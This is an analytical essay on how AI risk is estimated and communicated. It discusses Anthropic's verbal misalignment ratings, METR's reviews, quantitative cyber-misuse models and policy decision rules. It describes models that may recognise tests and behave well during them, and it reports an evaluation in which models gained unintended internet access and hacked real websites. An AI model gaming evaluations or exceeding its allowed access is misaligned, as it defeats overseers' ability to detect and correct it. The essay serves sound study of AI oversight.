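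The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, and governments that wait for proof may act too late. This description is fair, but it doesn't help governments choose. How long they should wait depends on how likely the harm is to come before the proof, and experts disagree about that.

### What does "low" mean?

Anthropic has published a series of judgments about its own models, all in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from misalignment as "low". It covers models up to 15 July, including one more capable than any the company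 had released.

Anthropic bases that rating on a formula. For each type of misalignment, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. It states these estimates in words instead of numbers. For example, it considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations. If they do, it considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

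Readers can only multiply these words by turning them into numbers. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60% will get:

0.05 × 0.4 = 2%

Someone who takes them to mean 0.1% and 80% will get:

0.001 × 0.2 = 0.02%

These are the chances that such misalignment exists and that the safeguards would fail to contain it, before considering whether it would lead to a catastrophe. They differ by a factor of 100, yet both readers could describe their answer as low. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, found the same problem in 1951, after his office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. He asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

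Even when an estimate is given as a number, people can disagree about whether it is low. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower, but because she gave a number, they could at least tell that they disagreed with her.

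Anthropic's rating of "low" also allows for errors in the safety argument itself, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommended. Anthropic concluded that its claims support a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *Anthropic Risk Report* and agrees with the decision. But readers can't tell how large an allowance Anthropic made.

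The same problem arises when a rating changes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), a news story about the August document, reports that Anthropic left its biological-weapons filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. After discovering this, Anthropic raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". An estimate should rise after such news, but readers can't tell from the two labels whether the risk doubled or increased a hundredfold.

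These ratings cover only models that already existed. Hubinger, one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report, puts his own estimate at over 10%, but most of that risk presumably comes from future models. The documents that inform release decisions leave those models out. thezvi would like future reports to project the risk from later models, which would require Anthropic to make the kind of forecast that people can't agree on.

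### What METR wanted to see

METR has reviewed several of these judgments. The table includes its findings on "automated R&D", the risk that AI takes over research and development, including AI development.

| Anthropic's judgment | METR's view |
|---|---|
| February 2026, automated R&D: very low | The report doesn't adequately support this |
| August 2026, misalignment: low | Probably right, but the evidence is far from adequate |
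| August 2026, automated R&D: low | Right, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The first finding comes from a review published in May (METR, 2026). The second comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and the third from *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

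Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but for a different reason. Anthropic's case depends heavily on not having found serious misalignment. It cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, and monitoring of how its own staff use them. The reviewers' best guess rested mainly on their view that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

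A clean test result is only as informative as the test. Suppose someone initially gives a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch the flaw 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If the tests would catch the problem only 30% of the time, the same clean result lowers the chance to 7.2%. If the model can always recognise a test and behave well during it, the chance stays at 10%. Two people can therefore apply the same theorem to the same clean record and reach estimates almost ten times apart. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models may realise they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

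There is some evidence on how much Anthropic would notice. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only from a large retrospective review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. These models weren't hiding anything, so a model trying to avoid detection would presumably be harder to catch. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and concluded from them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

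METR's reason for agreeing is easier to check, because testers can measure what a model can do. But an argument from limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable, while good evidence about a model's motives, or about the monitoring, might still apply to the next model.

None of this would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of public justification. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason for secrecy,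 but the public then has to take a low estimate on trust, just as it would Hubinger's high one. Narayanan and Kapoor exempt private companies from their standard, which seems too generous when the risk falls on everyone else.

### From a hacking scenario to a number

Some researchers are trying to replace the words with calculations. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, a 2025 paper by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm, choose a band of likelihood and severity for each, and record their evidence and assumptions. As with WASH-1400, the list of paths may be more useful than the total risk estimate.

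Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues went further in December 2025 with *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the French non-profit SaferAI. They built nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime, each for a particular kind of attack. The models start with four quantities: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.

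Here is how such a model works, with invented numbers. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 50 small companies a year, 4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage without AI is:

100 × 50 × 0.04 × $200,000 = $40 million

The modellers then break the attack into stages, such as getting into the network and spreading through it, using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK. They ask experts how each quantity would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. The experts answer separately, read one another's reasons and revise, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Suppose they conclude that AI would increase the number of groups by 20%, and the number of attacks per group and the success rate by 50% each:

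120 × 75 × 0.06 × $200,000 = $108 million

AI has multiplied the damage by 2.7. The experts also give ranges, and a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total. If the plausible increases run from 0% to 50% for the number of groups and from 10% to 150% for each of the other two factors, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.2 to 9.4. The extremes are unlikely if the experts' errors are independent, since all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. That is much more likely if one mistaken belief about AI influenced them all.

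Incident reports can help with the starting figures, although victims don't report every attack. The increases come from judgment. Barrett and colleagues tie them to scores on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, but someone has to decide what a score on hacking problems implies about what a criminal could do against real defences. They also used AI models to simulate additional experts. This makes it easy to produce estimates for many scenarios, but the models may just repeat what people have already written, as Kauk suspected they did when estimating the risk of extinction.

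Still, someone who doubts the $108 million can identify the input they dispute, and next year's crime figures will provide some evidence. An analyst could draw the same kind of diagram for loss of control, but would have no baseline like the $40 million to multiply. The method works best for harms that frequentists already accept as measurable. This may be one reason the EU's code allows numbers without requiring them.

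### Rules that need no agreed probability

A government or company can also choose a rule that doesn't mention probability. The most common kind sets a threshold on observed abilities. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer has to add specified protections or stop. People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 30% can agree on such a rule in advance.

They still have to choose the threshold, which means judging which abilities come before a disaster and how long before. They must also believe that testers will notice those abilities in time. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models get larger. METR's finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July shows that people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even after extensive testing.

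Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report announced new wording for two, one on automating AI research and one on novel biological and chemical weapons. thezvi expects any leading lab to rewrite a threshold if its model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous without crossing one. If he's right, companies act on their own current estimate of the risk, and a threshold only reflects the estimate they held when they wrote it.

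Precaution is an older rule, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration at the UN's 1992 environment summit. The declaration holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This answers people who want proof before acting on AI. But governments still have to decide which threats count, or they would also need to prepare for alien invasions, and the obvious way to exclude an invasion is to judge one too unlikely. Restricting AI could also have bad outcomes, such as diseases remaining uncured for longer. A strict rule of avoiding the worst case doesn't determine which of these outcomes are realistic enough to count.

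Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asks whether the policies shouldn't also do well if the risk is high. To see why that matters, suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. Better incident reporting and security would reduce its chance by a tenth, and would save 1 unit anyway by preventing ordinary accidents. A long pause in development would cost 50 units and reduce the chance by four-fifths. The table gives the total expected cost of each policy, with made-up figures:

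| Policy | Risk 0.1% | Risk 1% | Risk 10% | Risk 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Reporting and security | −0.1 | 8 | 89 | 269 |
| Long pause | 50.2 | 52 | 70 | 110 |

Reporting and security beat doing nothing in every column, so people with any of these estimates should be able to support them. That may be enough to get a good deal of useful policy passed. But the pause is better than both if the risk is above about 7%.

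Someone who doesn't want to pick a column could use minimax regret, a rule that selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy in the same column. If the estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the largest regret is 19 for reporting and security and about 50 for the pause, so the rule selects reporting and security. If they run up to 30%, the largest regret for reporting and security rises to 159, and the rule selects the pause. People using the rule don't have to agree on a probability, but they still have to agree on whether 30% is a credible one.

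They also have to estimate how much each policy would achieve, which another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers considers the bigger problem. For climate change, economists can describe what companies would emit if nobody tried to reduce emissions. AI has no such baseline, because developers already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A safety rule's effect on the risk is hard to measure without knowing how much of that work companies would have done anyway.
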